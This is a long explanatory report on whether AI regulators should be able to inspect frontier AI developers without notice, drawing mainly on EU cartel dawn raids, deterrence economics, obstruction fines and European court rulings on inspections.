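# Should AI regulators be able to inspect developers without notice?

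## What an unannounced inspection is and when surprise matters

An unannounced inspection is a visit, without notice, by officials with legal authority to enter a company's premises and examine its records. Competition authorities carry out these inspections, which competition lawyers call dawn raids, when they suspect a cartel. Drug regulators also inspect factories without notice, and financial regulators do the same at some investment firms. Depending on the country's law, officials may copy or seize records, seal rooms and question staff.

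The same power is now debated for developers, the companies that train AI models, and above all for those that build frontier models, the most capable models of their time. A developer learns things about such a model that outsiders cannot observe, such as how it behaved in tests, how staff used it before release, and what they wrote to each other about its risks. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a paper on models that companies use in-house, says that information leaves the company only when the company chooses to disclose it. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and other groups complained to the leaders of the US Senate that the companies' voluntary commitments to transparency "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The groups asked for mandatory, independent audits but not for surprise visits. Opinions on whether regulators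 also need surprise visits range from broad support to outright rejection.

The broadest proposal is a general power to inspect at any time, without notice or prior suspicion. *AI Systems of Concern* (Matteucci, Avin and colleagues, 2023) includes a version of it among its policies for discussion, under which regulators would have access to staff and facilities, with "regular and/or random inspections".

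A narrower power would let regulators inspect without notice only if they had grounds for suspicion and someone independent, usually a judge, had approved the visit. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), applies this idea to states. An executive council could order a "challenge inspection" by consensus if it had credible information about dangerous AI work, and the host state would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. No state would face more than 20 such inspections a year unless the council changed the limit.

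Some people doubt that visits of any kind tell outsiders enough, and would prefer to have outsiders based at the company. Officials could supervise developers permanently, as they do large banks. Or evaluators could work inside a company under an agreement with it, as Dario Amodei, the head of the developer Anthropic, offered in September 2026. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that Amodei promised the evaluators desks, access badges and the right to publish key findings without editorial control.

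Others think regulators need no new power. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, has objected even to the auditing and data-sharing duties in a bipartisan US bill, saying they put trade secrets and private records at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Opponents can also point to regulators' existing powers. Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that since August 2026 the European Commission can demand documentation from developers and run its own evaluations of their models. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that national authorities in the EU can already make unannounced visits for AI systems sold as products.

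*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises a deeper objection. Drug inspectors, tax officials and competition authorities routinely see confidential records, but they do so because governments first decided what companies must do. Governments do not yet know whether and how to regulate AI, and an inspector with no rules to enforce has little to check. This objection is weaker now than it was in 2025, because in July 2026 Illinois adopted a law requiring leading developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and submit to annual outside audits against those plans (NYU Stern, *Show Your Work*, 2026). Plans that developers write themselves are a limited set of rules, but an inspector can compare them with the company's records.

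### Five kinds of access

Much of the disagreement is about who picks the documents and how long the company has to prepare. The main kinds of access differ in both respects.

| Kind of access | Who chooses the documents | Warning the company gets |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced inspection | The officials, on the spot, within the subject of their authorisation | None, or minutes at the door |
| Information request | The officials describe what they want; the company searches and selects | Usually days or weeks, up to the deadline |
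| Announced audit | The auditor, within terms agreed with the company or set by law | Usually weeks or months |
| Criminal search | Police or prosecutors, within the limits of a warrant | None |
| Supervision | The officials, from whatever their standing access shows them | No single visit to warn of; the company knows that officials are always looking |

An information request is a legal demand that a company find and hand over specified information by a deadline. In competition cases, the European Commission may ask for hundreds of thousands of documents, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*, including drafts, which it believes reveal a company's true intentions. But the company does the searching, and officials can only ask about things they have some reason to think exist. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* treats this as the central weakness of information requests for AI,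 because a regulator that has never heard of an in-house model cannot demand its test results.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. According to the paper, outside assessors who see non-public material today usually do so under individually negotiated contracts, and the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. A law can reduce that influence without sending in officials. The FRONTIER Act, a bill, would require the largest developers to retain a government-licensed private verifier with access to unredacted records "at any time" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Such an audit could come with almost as little warning as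 an unannounced inspection, although the developer would still be the verifier's client.

A criminal search collects evidence of a crime, whereas an inspection may only check whether a company follows the rules. The company may find it hard to tell the two apart on the day. In Australia the competition, securities and tax authorities all have raid powers, but a magistrate or judge must first issue a warrant that sets out the suspected breaches and the kind of evidence officials may look for. Officials use a power that requires this much process sparingly. Mallesons' *Regulatory investigations and dawn raids* counts six such raids by the competition authority in 2021/22 and four in 2022/23.

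Supervision means continuing oversight by officials with standing access to a company. Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* describes officials who review internal documents, observe meetings, interview employees at all levels and have discretion to act on what they learn. An embedded evaluator may see much the same material, but only by agreement with the developer and with no legal power to demand it.

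### When surprise helps and when it does not

Surprise matters when a company could change what inspectors are coming to see within the notice period. Inspectors who announce themselves would then see whatever the company has prepared. If the change would take longer than the notice period, they would see much the same thing with or without notice.

Surprise matters when an inspector is looking for something that can be changed quickly. A kennel owner can scrub the runs, fill the water bowls and move a sick dog to a friend's barn in one evening. Under a Kansas statute that the Tenth Circuit (2024) considered, a licence holder must make the premises available within 30 minutes of an inspector's arrival, which is enough time to drive home but not to clean up. By contrast, a month's notice would not change the width of a staircase that a fire officer comes to measure. An appointment even helps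 in that case, since someone will be there with the keys and the floor plans.

Competition authorities mainly fear that companies will destroy or alter evidence. Financier Worldwide's *Remaining dawn raid ready* (2025) calls surprise crucial because it significantly reduces this risk. Companies can also tidy up for an inspection, which is more innocent and probably more common. Staff destroy nothing, but during the visit they follow procedures that they ignore for the rest of the year.

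*Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on the design of AI audits, cites a study of nursing homes in which unannounced inspections gave better information about the quality of care, while announced ones could be better suited to identifying organisational problems. Staff who expect an inspector can improve their care for a day, but a week's notice is too short to rebuild a home's management, and it lets managers prepare to explain how the home runs. The finding is only a limited guide to AI, because inspectors can watch care being given, whereas most of what matters at a developer is in files.

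Short notice is a compromise that works only for some kinds of evidence. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) distinguish periodic inspections of data centres from continuous monitoring and from challenge inspections, which inspectors can call at short notice when they suspect a breach. With the 24 hours' notice in the draft treaty, a developer would have little time to empty a hall full of AI chips but plenty of time to delete a log. Wasil and colleagues list doctored logs among the ways to evade a data centre inspection.

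A legal duty to keep evidence can partly substitute for surprise. The UK introduced a duty to preserve relevant documents in 2025, and its competition authority can now impose larger fines on businesses and individuals who do not comply with its inquiries, according to Mayer Brown's *Competition Dawn Raids* (2026). The duty makes deleting files riskier but does little about deletions that go unnoticed. Another partial substitute is a copy of the records held by someone else, such as a supplier. A company gains nothing by erasing its own records if the supplier will produce the same ones.

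Surprise also ends quickly. Once officials reach the front desk, everyone in the building knows, and colleagues in other offices know within minutes. Anything the inspectors haven't secured by then is about as vulnerable as it would have been if they had given notice.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

An inspection may uncover a breach, but regulators also hope that the prospect of one will prevent breaches. Deterrence in this sense is the effect of possible detection and punishment on conduct before any inspection takes place. The economist Gary Becker gave the reasoning its standard form in 1968. For a company that weighs only money, breaking a rule pays when

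gain > chance of detection × penalty.

Suppose a developer can save €10 million by skipping legally required safety tests, and the fine for doing so is €50 million. If the chance of detection is 10 percent, the expected penalty is €5 million, so skipping the tests pays. The legislature could raise the expected penalty to €12.5 million by increasing the fine to €125 million. The regulator could achieve the same result with the original fine by raising the chance of detection to 25 percent.

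To catch a breach, officials must first inspect the company and then find the evidence. Surprise affects the chance of finding it. Suppose, using invented figures, that officials visit one developer in five each year. If announced visits uncover an existing breach one time in four, the yearly chance of detection is 5 percent. If unannounced visits uncover it three times in four, the chance is 15 percent with the same number of visits. The argument for the power to inspect without notice depends heavily on how much surprise adds to the rate of discovery, which is an empirical question.

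Detection matters more where the law limits the fine. EU law caps fines on providers of general-purpose models (its term for developers that place such models on the market) at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion can therefore be fined at most €600 million. If a breach is worth €90 million to that company, even the maximum fine deters it only when the chance of detection is above 15 percent.

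Inspections cannot deter a violation that gains a developer more than the penalty, even if detection is certain. The FRONTIER Act would set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a single violation lasting 90 days could cost $90 million. The bill's top tier begins at $5 billion in revenue over three years, or about $417 million a quarter. If the violation protected 25% of a developer's revenue from those 90 days, about $104 million at that threshold, the developer would still gain more than the maximum fine.

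The formula leaves out a lot. Companies respond to the chance of detection as their managers perceive it, and a penalty includes lost customers and lawsuits as well as the fine. Employees who face personal fines or prison may be more cautious than their employer. Many breaches also come from haste or confusion rather than calculation. An inspection can still find those, but the threat of one will prevent fewer of them.

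### What a developer holds, and where

The chance of finding a breach depends on where the evidence is. A drug factory has its vats and batch records at one address, while an AI developer's equipment and records are more spread out.

The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make up a model. Anyone who has them and enough suitable computers can run the model. They are stored in the data centres where the developer trains the model and in those where it runs the model for users, so there are normally several copies, and there may be none in the developer's office. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment in training, usually on storage close to the training computers. Checkpoints take up a lot of room, and developers delete old ones just to free space, so a missing checkpoint proves little.

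Logs are records that computers make automatically. Training logs show when a run took place, with what settings and on how many chips. Test logs show which tasks a model received in an evaluation, what it did and how it scored. Both are usually stored in the developer's databases, on its own or rented machines, or in an outside software supplier's systems. Usage logs record what customers or staff asked a model to do and what it answered. When customers reach the model through another company's cloud service, that company may keep some of these logs. Access logs show which employees opened which files and are normally stored in the security team's systems.

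Internal records are the messages, test reports, risk assessments and minutes that people at the company write. Brundage and colleagues also count emails and tickets, the short entries in which engineers report and assign problems. Most of this material is stored on commercial email, chat and document services, with some copies on laptops and phones. These records are the closest thing a developer has to the evidence competition officials look for in a cartel case, because they can show what people knew and when.

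Most of this may be outside the country carrying out the inspection. Developers rent computing power from cloud companies, often in several countries, and an official's right to enter premises generally ends at the border. What officials can examine from the developer's office therefore depends largely on whether the law lets them require an employee to log in and open files stored elsewhere. Financier Worldwide's *Dawn raids in the UK* reports that the UK's proposed reforms for its competition authority included a stronger power to obtain electronic information stored remotely. *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission's draft procedural rules of March 2026 for AI models named hosting infrastructure alongside source code and weights. If the machines are in Texas and the officials are in Brussels, the officials will need the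 developer's staff to log in for them, or help from the American authorities.

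## Raids on suspected cartels in the European Union

European cartel investigators have dealt with files on distant servers for years, and with secretive companies for much longer. A cartel is a group of competitors who secretly agree on prices, divide up customers or limit output. Customers who overpay rarely know it, so the proof usually lies in the companies' files and their employees' memories. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law alongside national authorities, can enter a company's offices to look for it. Its powers come from Regulation 1/2003, which has applied since May 2004 and which the Commission evaluated in 2024.

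### From suspicion to the front door

A raid starts with a reason to suspect a particular infringement. A cartel member may have confessed, a customer may have complained, or officials may have noticed prices moving together. The EU courts require the Commission to hold reasonably serious evidence before it orders an inspection, so it cannot raid a company just to see what it finds.

The Commission then adopts an inspection decision. Under Article 20 of the regulation, as reproduced by EUR-Lex (2009), the decision must state the subject and purpose of the inspection, the date on which it begins, the possible fines and the company's right to challenge it in court. The stated subject sets the limits of the search. The Commission consults the competition authority of the country concerned, whose officials can join the inspection with the same powers, but gives the company no advance notice.

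Under EU law, the Commission can inspect business premises without a judge's approval. If a company refuses entry, the member state must help the Commission get in, with police if necessary, and some countries' laws require a court order for that help. The Commission can ask for the order in advance in case the company refuses. The national judge checks that the Commission's inspection decision is authentic and that the planned use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask the Commission to explain its grounds for suspicion. But the judge cannot demand the Commission's file or rule that the inspection is unnecessary.

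Homes get more protection than business premises. Under Article 21, the Commission must reasonably suspect that the home contains business records that could help prove a serious infringement, and a national judge must approve the visit beforehand. Officials in a home may examine and copy records, but they cannot seal rooms or demand explanations.

### Inside the building

The officials identify themselves and hand over a certified copy of the decision, which they do not have to justify or expand on. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory note on Commission inspections pursuant to Article 20(4)* (2021), last revised in 2024, the company may call its outside lawyers, but the officials will accept only a short delay before they start examining records. In the meantime, they can enter and take over the offices of their choice.

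Much of the early work concerns the company's computer systems. Officials can require staff to explain how these are organised, provide administrator rights, block individual user accounts and disconnect running computers from the network. They can also have staff switch on a "litigation hold", which stops a system from deleting messages. These steps prolong the effect of surprise, because a manager in another city cannot empty a mailbox once the company's technicians have locked it. Officials can ask for log files showing how the technicians carried out each instruction.

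The search covers cloud services, servers, laptops, phones and backup tapes. It also covers private devices that employees use for work, if the officials find them on the premises. The officials use forensic software to copy the data exactly, including deleted data that it can recover, and then search the copies. If they select one attachment to an email, they may take the whole email with all its attachments.

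Officials may also ask any employee to explain facts or documents related to the inspection, and may record the answers. If the employee had no authority to speak for the company, the company gets a deadline to correct what the employee said. Outside a raid, the Commission can invite people to interviews but cannot compel them to attend, according to the law firm Paul Weiss (2025). A raid is therefore the only time a company risks a fine if its staff refuse to answer questions in person.

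Raids often last several days. Officials can seal a room overnight with a sticker that shows if someone has opened the door, and the company is responsible for keeping the seal intact. If the officials still have data to search at the end of the visit, they can put a copy in a sealed envelope and take it to Brussels. The Commission invites the company to watch officials open the envelope and finish the search, and the company can claim back the extra cost. The company also receives a copy of everything the officials select, and can object that a document is outside the subject of the inspection or is confidential advice from a lawyer. The Commission may use the material only for the purpose for which it was collected.

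Under Article 23, the Commission can fine a company up to 1 percent of its yearly turnover for breaking a seal, producing incomplete records or giving misleading answers, and up to 10 percent for the cartel itself. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, those limits are €200 million and €2 billion. The limit for the same company under the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models is €600 million. If a company refuses to submit to an inspection, the Commission can also charge it up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of refusal, or about €2.7 million a day in this example.

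### What the raids have yielded

The Commission announces its inspections one at a time. In 2023 it announced visits in at least six industries: fragrances, energy drinks, artificial turf, medical devices, construction chemicals and online food delivery. Not all were about cartels. The visit to a medical device maker, for example, concerned suspected abuse of a dominant position.

The outcomes of investigations are better documented. *Support Study for the Evaluation of Regulations 1/2003 and 773/2004* (Steppe, Devroe and colleagues, 2024), which the Commission paid for, counted 215 decisions on the substance of competition cases between May 2004 and December 2022 and sorted them by how each investigation began.

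| Type of case | Confession under the leniency programme | Commission's own initiative | Formal complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartels | 91 | 21 | 0 | 112 |
| Other agreements between companies | 0 | 44 | 13 | 57 |
| Abuse of a dominant position | 0 | 28 | 16 | 44 |
| Agreement and abuse together | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 91 | 94 | 30 | 215 |

The Commission therefore adopted about six cartel decisions a year, and 81 percent of them began with a confession. Just over one a year began on the Commission's own initiative, a category that includes cases prompted by informal complaints. By August 2024 the total for all types of case was 225, according to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024).

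These figures describe how cases began, so they do not measure how many decisions relied on seized material. A case that began with a confession may still have depended on emails found in a raid. The figures also leave out raids that led to no decision, such as the Commission's raids on BP, Shell and Statoil in May 2013 over suspected manipulation of oil price benchmarks. The Commission dropped its investigation of the three companies in 2015. The figures cover only part of Europe's enforcement. Between 2007 and 2022 the Commission adopted 127 decisions prohibiting anticompetitive conduct, while national authorities in the EU and the UK adopted 931 under the same EU rules.

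Raids can start a successful case without a company confessing first. In June 2025 the Commission fined the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for agreeing not to hire each other's staff, exchanging sensitive information and dividing up national markets. It had opened the case on its own initiative after receiving an anonymous tip and information from a national authority, and had raided the companies in 2022 and 2023.

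That case took three years from the first raid to the fine, which is quick. Steppe and colleagues found that prohibition decisions took an average of 4.2 years when the Commission had acted on its own initiative and 4.5 years after a leniency application. Such delays do little harm in a cartel case, because the fine is for past conduct. An AI regulator that wanted to stop the release of a dangerous model would have to act on its findings within days or weeks.

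Lawyers who deal with the Commission mostly think that raids work. Of the 208 outside and in-house lawyers who answered Steppe and colleagues' question about effectiveness, 67 percent called inspections effective and another 20 percent called them effective but in need of improvement. Fewer thought raids were efficient. Of the 165 who answered that question, 27 percent called them efficient, 25 percent called them inefficient, and the rest wanted improvements. About one in eight of the 165 questioned whether raids were more efficient than information requests, which can produce similar results with less disruption. Most of these lawyers had represented or worked for companies under investigation, so they had little reason to favor the Commission. But they know only the cases they worked on and cannot say what a raid missed.

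### How raids and confessions feed each other

The leniency programme, which the Commission introduced in 1996, offers full immunity from fines to the first cartel member that reports the cartel and supplies enough evidence. Companies that come forward later can have their fines reduced if their evidence adds significant value. The reduction is 30 to 50 percent for the first of them, 20 to 30 percent for the second and up to 20 percent for the rest.

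Confessions make raids more productive. A company that applies for immunity can tell officials which competitors took part, who attended the meetings and where they kept their notes. The officials can then write a precise inspection decision and go straight to the right offices. The applicant must keep its application secret, because the other members would delete files if they learned of it. The Commission can ask the applicant to stay in contact with the cartel for a while so that its sudden silence does not alert the others to the raid.

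Raids also produce confessions. Suppose a cartel member faces a fine of €200 million and thinks it has a 5 percent chance of being caught. Its expected fine is €10 million, so it has little reason to confess. If officials then raid its offices and copy its sales director's mailbox, and the company now puts the chance of a fine at 70 percent, its expected fine rises to €140 million. Confessing in return for a 40 percent reduction becomes the better choice, because the company would pay €120 million. It also has to hurry, because a competitor raided on the same morning has the same incentive, and the largest reduction goes to the first company to confess.

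The truck manufacturer MAN reported a cartel in its industry in 2010, and the Commission raided other truck makers in January 2011. Within about a month, Volvo, Daimler and Iveco had also applied for leniency. In 2016 MAN paid no fine, and the other three received reductions of 40, 30 and 10 percent for their cooperation. The Commission counts this as a leniency case in its statistics, although three of the four applications came after a raid.

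It is very hard to measure what raids alone contribute. Companies may confess because they fear a raid, so a count of the cases that began with a confession understates the contribution of raids. Counting every case that included a raid overstates it, since in many of them officials were confirming what an informant had already told them. To separate the effects of raids and leniency, a researcher would need a period in which the Commission had only one of them. Before 1996 it had raids and no leniency programme, but the law, the fines and the economy were different too.

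The best evidence on confessions comes from the United States, which strengthened its own leniency programme in 1993. Nathan Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) found that the number of cartels discovered rose just after the change and later fell below its pre-1993 level, as one would expect if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones.

A regulator of AI developers could not count on the same effect. Leniency works because several companies share a secret and each fears that another will reveal it. A developer that hides a bad test result usually has no partner company that could report it. Its employees know the secret, though, so protecting and rewarding whistleblowers might serve some of the same purpose as leniency. Without such informants, an AI regulator's cases might resemble the Commission's 21 own-initiative cartel decisions more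 than its 91 others.

### What the deterrence studies measured

A cartel that never forms leaves no trace, so economists have studied deterrence indirectly. One method uses share prices. In an event study, researchers first estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market. They then calculate the abnormal return on the day of some news:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return),

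where α and β describe the company's usual relation to the market. If a share normally moves in step with the market (α = 0, β = 1), and it falls by 4 percent on a day when the market falls by 1 percent, its abnormal return is −3 percent. Adding up the abnormal returns over a few days around the news gives an estimate of what the news cost shareholders.

*The Effect of EU Antitrust Investigations and Fines on a Firm's Valuation* (2013), by Luca Aguzzoni, Gregor Langus and Massimo Motta, found that a surprise inspection reduced a company's share price by about 2.9 percent on average, and that a decision against the company reduced it by about 3.6 percent. *The Impact of European Antitrust Policy* (2016), by Andrea Günster and Mathijs van Dijk, studied 253 companies in 118 European cases between 1974 and 2004, and found that share prices fell by almost 5 percent after raids and about 2 percent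 after decisions. A company worth €10 billion would therefore lose about €290 million of its value after a raid by the first estimate, and almost €500 million by the second.

Fines explain only a small part of these losses. Aguzzoni and colleagues attributed less than a tenth of the total loss to the fine, and Günster and van Dijk attributed at most a quarter to fines and legal costs. The rest may reflect damages claims, a worse reputation or the end of the cartel's profits, which Aguzzoni and colleagues thought was the main reason. If so, most of the fall reflects the loss of profits that the company should never have earned. Losing them is a weaker deterrent than a penalty of the same size, because a company that never joined a cartel would not have had those profits either.

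The two studies show that raids surprise investors and that investors take them seriously, but they cannot show that raids deterred any manager from joining a cartel. Both also cover only listed companies in cases that led to a decision. A raid that does not lead to a decision may cost a company much less, and an unlisted family business has no share price that could fall. The evidence is even weaker for AI. Shareholders in a listed developer would presumably dislike a raid, but its effect on the share price would depend on what they feared officials would find.

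Other studies have estimated how many cartels authorities catch. In *Price Fixing* (1991), Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard used the lifespans of known American cartels to estimate that a cartel in the United States had a 13 to 17 percent chance of being caught each year. If that chance is the same every year, the higher it is, the shorter cartels last on average. At 13 percent, the average cartel would last nearly eight years before detection, and about half would survive the first five. Emmanuel Combe, Constance Monnier and Renaud Legal applied the method to European cases in *Cartels* (2008) and estimated a yearly chance of about 13 percent.

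Both estimates apply only to cartels that authorities eventually caught. Undetected cartels may be better organised or more careful, which would make the true chance lower for the average cartel, so the estimates are best read as upper limits.

Peter Ormosi tried to get around this problem in *A Tip of the Iceberg?* (2014) with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose a biologist catches 100 fish in a lake, tags them and puts them back. If 20 of the next 100 fish caught have tags, the lake probably holds about 500. Ormosi treated companies that the Commission had caught more than once like the tagged fish, and concluded that authorities discover fewer than a fifth of the companies that take part in cartels. However, a company that has paid one cartel fine may give up cartels or learn to hide them better, and either would distort the estimate.

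In Becker's formula, if the chance of ever being caught is one in five, the penalty must be at least five times the gain to deter a cartel. But none of these estimates isolates the contribution of raids, because they cover every way an authority can discover a cartel. The Commission also raids only companies it already suspects, so researchers cannot compare raided companies with similar ones that were left alone, as some field experiments on other kinds of inspection have done.

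### Broken seals and deleted messages

Companies sometimes interfere with a raid after it has begun. In May 2006 Commission officials at the energy company E.ON in Munich put the documents they had collected in a room overnight and sealed the door. The next morning the seal showed the word "VOID", which appears when someone peels it off. E.ON suggested innocent causes, including vibrations, a cleaning product and the age of the seal. The Commission rejected these explanations and fined the company €38 million in 2008, and the EU courts upheld the fine. Nobody established whether any document had left the room, but under Article 23 the Commission can fine a company for a broken seal alone, even if the company was only negligent.

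During a raid in Prague in 2009, officials blocked several email accounts at the Czech energy group EPH. Someone at the company restored access to one account, and staff diverted incoming emails from others. EPH was fined €2.5 million. Steppe and colleagues list only three companies fined for obstructing inspections in the 18 years to the end of 2022: E.ON, EPH and the French group Suez Environnement, which paid €8 million for a broken seal. Obstruction may be rare, or officials may rarely notice it.

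In the fourth case, the Commission raided several fragrance makers in March 2023, including International Flavors and Fragrances. After learning of the raid, a senior employee at that company deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor. The Commission's forensic specialists noticed the deletion and recovered the messages. In June 2024 the Commission fined the company €15.9 million, about 0.15 percent of its turnover. It had halved the fine because the company admitted the facts and helped recover the messages.

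These fines can be small compared with what a company could save by deleting a message. Suppose the company with a turnover of €20 billion would be fined €1 billion for a cartel, and one chat is the only proof. If officials notice and recover deleted chats half the time, deleting this one saves the company €500 million on average. Even at the maximum of €200 million, the expected fine for obstruction is only €100 million. The Commission can narrow the gap by increasing the cartel fine when a company has obstructed the investigation. But a higher maximum fine for obstruction would not deter deletions that leave no trace.

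The person holding the phone probably makes no such calculation. The Commission can fine only companies, so an employee who deletes messages in a panic may be thinking mainly of dismissal or of prosecution under national law. The technical measures at the start of a raid therefore do more than the fines to protect evidence, and they work best on systems that the company controls. About one in ten of the lawyers whom Steppe and colleagues asked about digitisation thought that electronic records were harder to destroy than paper, since backups and forensic tools usually expose a deletion.

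### Remote work, messaging apps and the cloud

Regulation 1/2003 ties the Commission's search powers to specific premises. Officials can search a private phone that an employee uses for work if they find it at the office. If the employee is working from home that day, the phone is probably there too, and officials need either the employee's cooperation or a separate decision and a judge's approval to reach it. The Commission could plan for this by raiding several homes on the same morning, but it would need to know in advance whose homes to choose.

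Messaging apps cause a different problem, because many can delete messages automatically after a day or a week. Surprise doesn't help when the messages are gone before anyone plans a raid. Ordinary retention policies can also destroy evidence before a raid, although most take much longer. Steppe and colleagues asked lawyers how long companies keep documents. Most said five to ten years, but a few said that some types, such as emails, often last less than a year. Only 28 percent of those who answered a related question said that companies preserve documents when they know of a possible infringement, and 62 percent said they did not know.

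Cloud storage has made raids both easier and harder. Nearly half of the 180 lawyers who commented on digitisation said that it made inspections more effective, because officials can reach a large amount of company data from one place and search it by keyword. About one in ten noted that data may be on a server in a country where the Commission has no jurisdiction. When asked about seals, 34 percent of lawyers said that physical seals still had an important role, while 31 percent said that they had become obsolete. Some suggested digital seals that would lock files in the cloud, but others warned that locking too much could stop a business from operating.

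In April 2024 the Commission raided the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, under a regulation on foreign subsidies that gives it inspection powers similar to those it has in cartel cases. It asked for access to employees' mailboxes, which Nuctech stored in China. The company objected that Chinese law restricted the transfer of the data and asked the EU courts to suspend the request. They refused, and the Court of Justice issued the final refusal in March 2025. This interim ruling did not settle the case, but it supports the view that a company with an office in the EU cannot withhold records simply by storing them outside the EU. For AI developers with European offices and American servers, the power to demand such records may matter more than the power to enter a building.

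The Commission has also become stricter about the information companies give it after a raid. Cleary Gottlieb's *EC Publishes 2025 Competition Policy Report* notes that the Commission is less willing to overlook procedural missteps. In September 2025 it fined Eurofield, an artificial turf company, and Unanime Sport about €172,000 for an incomplete answer to an information request. The fine was small, but the case shows that officials still depend on companies' own searches for much of what they did not copy during the raid.

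The Commission's 2024 evaluation found that the regulation and its implementing rules "have performed notably well" (quoted in Steptoe's *Regulation 1/2003*). The Commission was judging its own powers, although it drew on outside research. It was more critical of its investigative tools, however, and in its 2025 call for evidence, *EU antitrust procedural rules (revision)*, it conceded that its powers to inspect and to request information had become less effective as paper records disappeared and digital data was "exploding".

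The same document considered three new powers. The Commission could order a company to preserve digital and physical information, with or without a raid. It could inspect all business records, wherever the company stored them, without entering any premises. It could also summon people and question them. According to Paul Weiss, the second power could lead to fully remote inspections of cloud data.

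A remote inspection would surprise the company only if it had to open its systems at once. Otherwise, the inspection would become an information request with a short deadline. A preservation order also warns the company that it is under suspicion, so it makes most sense just before or during a raid, or where the evidence is too scattered for officials to secure themselves. Such orders are still unusual in Europe. Of the 28 competition authorities that answered Steppe and colleagues' question about them, three said they could issue one, 14 said they could not, and 11 thought their existing powers might implicitly allow it.

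The consultation drew 82 responses. The European Commission's *Revision of Regulation 1/2003* (2025), a presentation to the member states, reported that national competition authorities generally supported all three powers, while other respondents called for accompanying safeguards. According to Hogan Lovells, another law firm, the responses combined support for stronger tools, including remote inspections, with demands for tighter limits on their scope. MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) reported that the Commission planned to publish its proposal in the third quarter of 2026 and expected member states to agree on it in 2027 or 2028. Until new rules apply, the Commission must still begin raids on suspected cartels in person.

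## Court limits on entering business premises

Companies have fought surprise inspections in court for more than half a century, and the limits they won would mostly apply to an AI regulator too. The European Commission can raid a company without a judge's approval, but only if it has evidence of a particular infringement. In the United States, an agency usually needs a judge's approval, which it can get without evidence against the company if it chose the company under a neutral plan.

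### Europe: judges before or after the raid

In January 1987, European Commission officials went to the German chemicals company Hoechst to look for evidence of a plastics cartel. Hoechst refused to let them in without a judge's warrant. The Commission charged it 1,000 ecus a day (the ecu was the forerunner of the euro). The officials got in ten weeks later, after a German court had issued a warrant.

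In *Hoechst* (1989), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the right to respect for the home did not cover business premises. But it also held that EU law protects companies against arbitrary or disproportionate intrusion, so the European Commission must tell a company what it suspects and what it is looking for. Officials may search for documents they did not already know about, since a right to see only those they could name in advance would be nearly useless.

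The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court and applies the European Convention on Human Rights, later extended the right to respect for the home to a lawyer's office in *Niemietz* (1992) and to companies' premises in *Colas Est* (2002). The Court of Justice took account of this later in 2002 in *Roquette Frères*, a case about a French starch maker suspected of fixing the price of sodium gluconate. That judgment settled how far a national judge may check a raid before approving the use of force, and it requires the Commission to explain its suspicion in enough detail for the judge to do so.

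The next important case was about how broad an inspection a single suspicion can justify. In 2009 the Commission raided the French cable maker Nexans under a decision that covered all electric cables. In *Nexans* (2012) the General Court, which hears these challenges first, found that the Commission had reasonable grounds for suspicion only about high-voltage underwater and underground cables, and annulled the rest of the decision. The Commission still fined Nexans about €71 million in 2014 over high-voltage cables. Nexans had also objected that officials copied employees' hard drives and finished searching them in Brussels. In 2020 the Court of Justice allowed this where it makes the search more effective or spares the company a longer disruption. An AI inspector with several terabytes of logs to read would probably rely on that ruling.

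In *Delta Pekárny* (2014), the human rights court found by four votes to three that a Czech inspection had breached the Convention. Competition officials had inspected a bakery in 2003 without a court order because they suspected it of fixing bread prices. They fined it 300,000 koruna, roughly €10,000, for refusing to let them examine some of its correspondence. Czech courts reviewed the fine, but not whether the inspection had been necessary or how far it went. Under the ruling, an authority can inspect without a warrant if a court can afterwards examine the facts as well as the law and give the company a real remedy.

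### What officials must know, and what they may look for

The Court of Justice applied the same reasoning in *Deutsche Bahn* (2015) and held that the Commission needs no prior approval, because the EU courts can fully review its inspections afterwards. But the court annulled two of the three inspections in the case. The Commission had first raided the railway group in March 2011 over the price of electricity for trains. Before the raid, it told its officials about a separate complaint concerning a subsidiary that ran freight terminals. The officials found documents about the terminals, and the Commission used them to order the two inspections that the court later annulled. Officials who come across evidence of another infringement by chance can use it to open a new investigation, but the Commission cannot tell them beforehand to look for it. Under the same rule, a regulator that sent officials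 to check how an AI developer protects its weights could not also tell them to look for suppressed test results.

The Commission's raids on French supermarkets in February 2017 failed in court because the Commission had not properly recorded its evidence. It suspected Casino and Les Mousquetaires, the group behind Intermarché, largely because of interviews with 13 of their suppliers. The law firm Hengeler Mueller (2022) notes that some interviews took place as late as the day before the inspection decision, and that officials drafted the minutes only after the decision. The Commission argued that it had no duty to record interviews before it formally opened an investigation. Stibbe's *French supermarket dawn raids down the drain* explains that the court disagreed, because the duty depends on the purpose of the interview, not the stage of the case. According to White & Case's *The EU Court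 of Justice annuls the inspection decisions*, this left no valid evidence to justify the raids, and in March 2023 the court annulled the decisions entirely.

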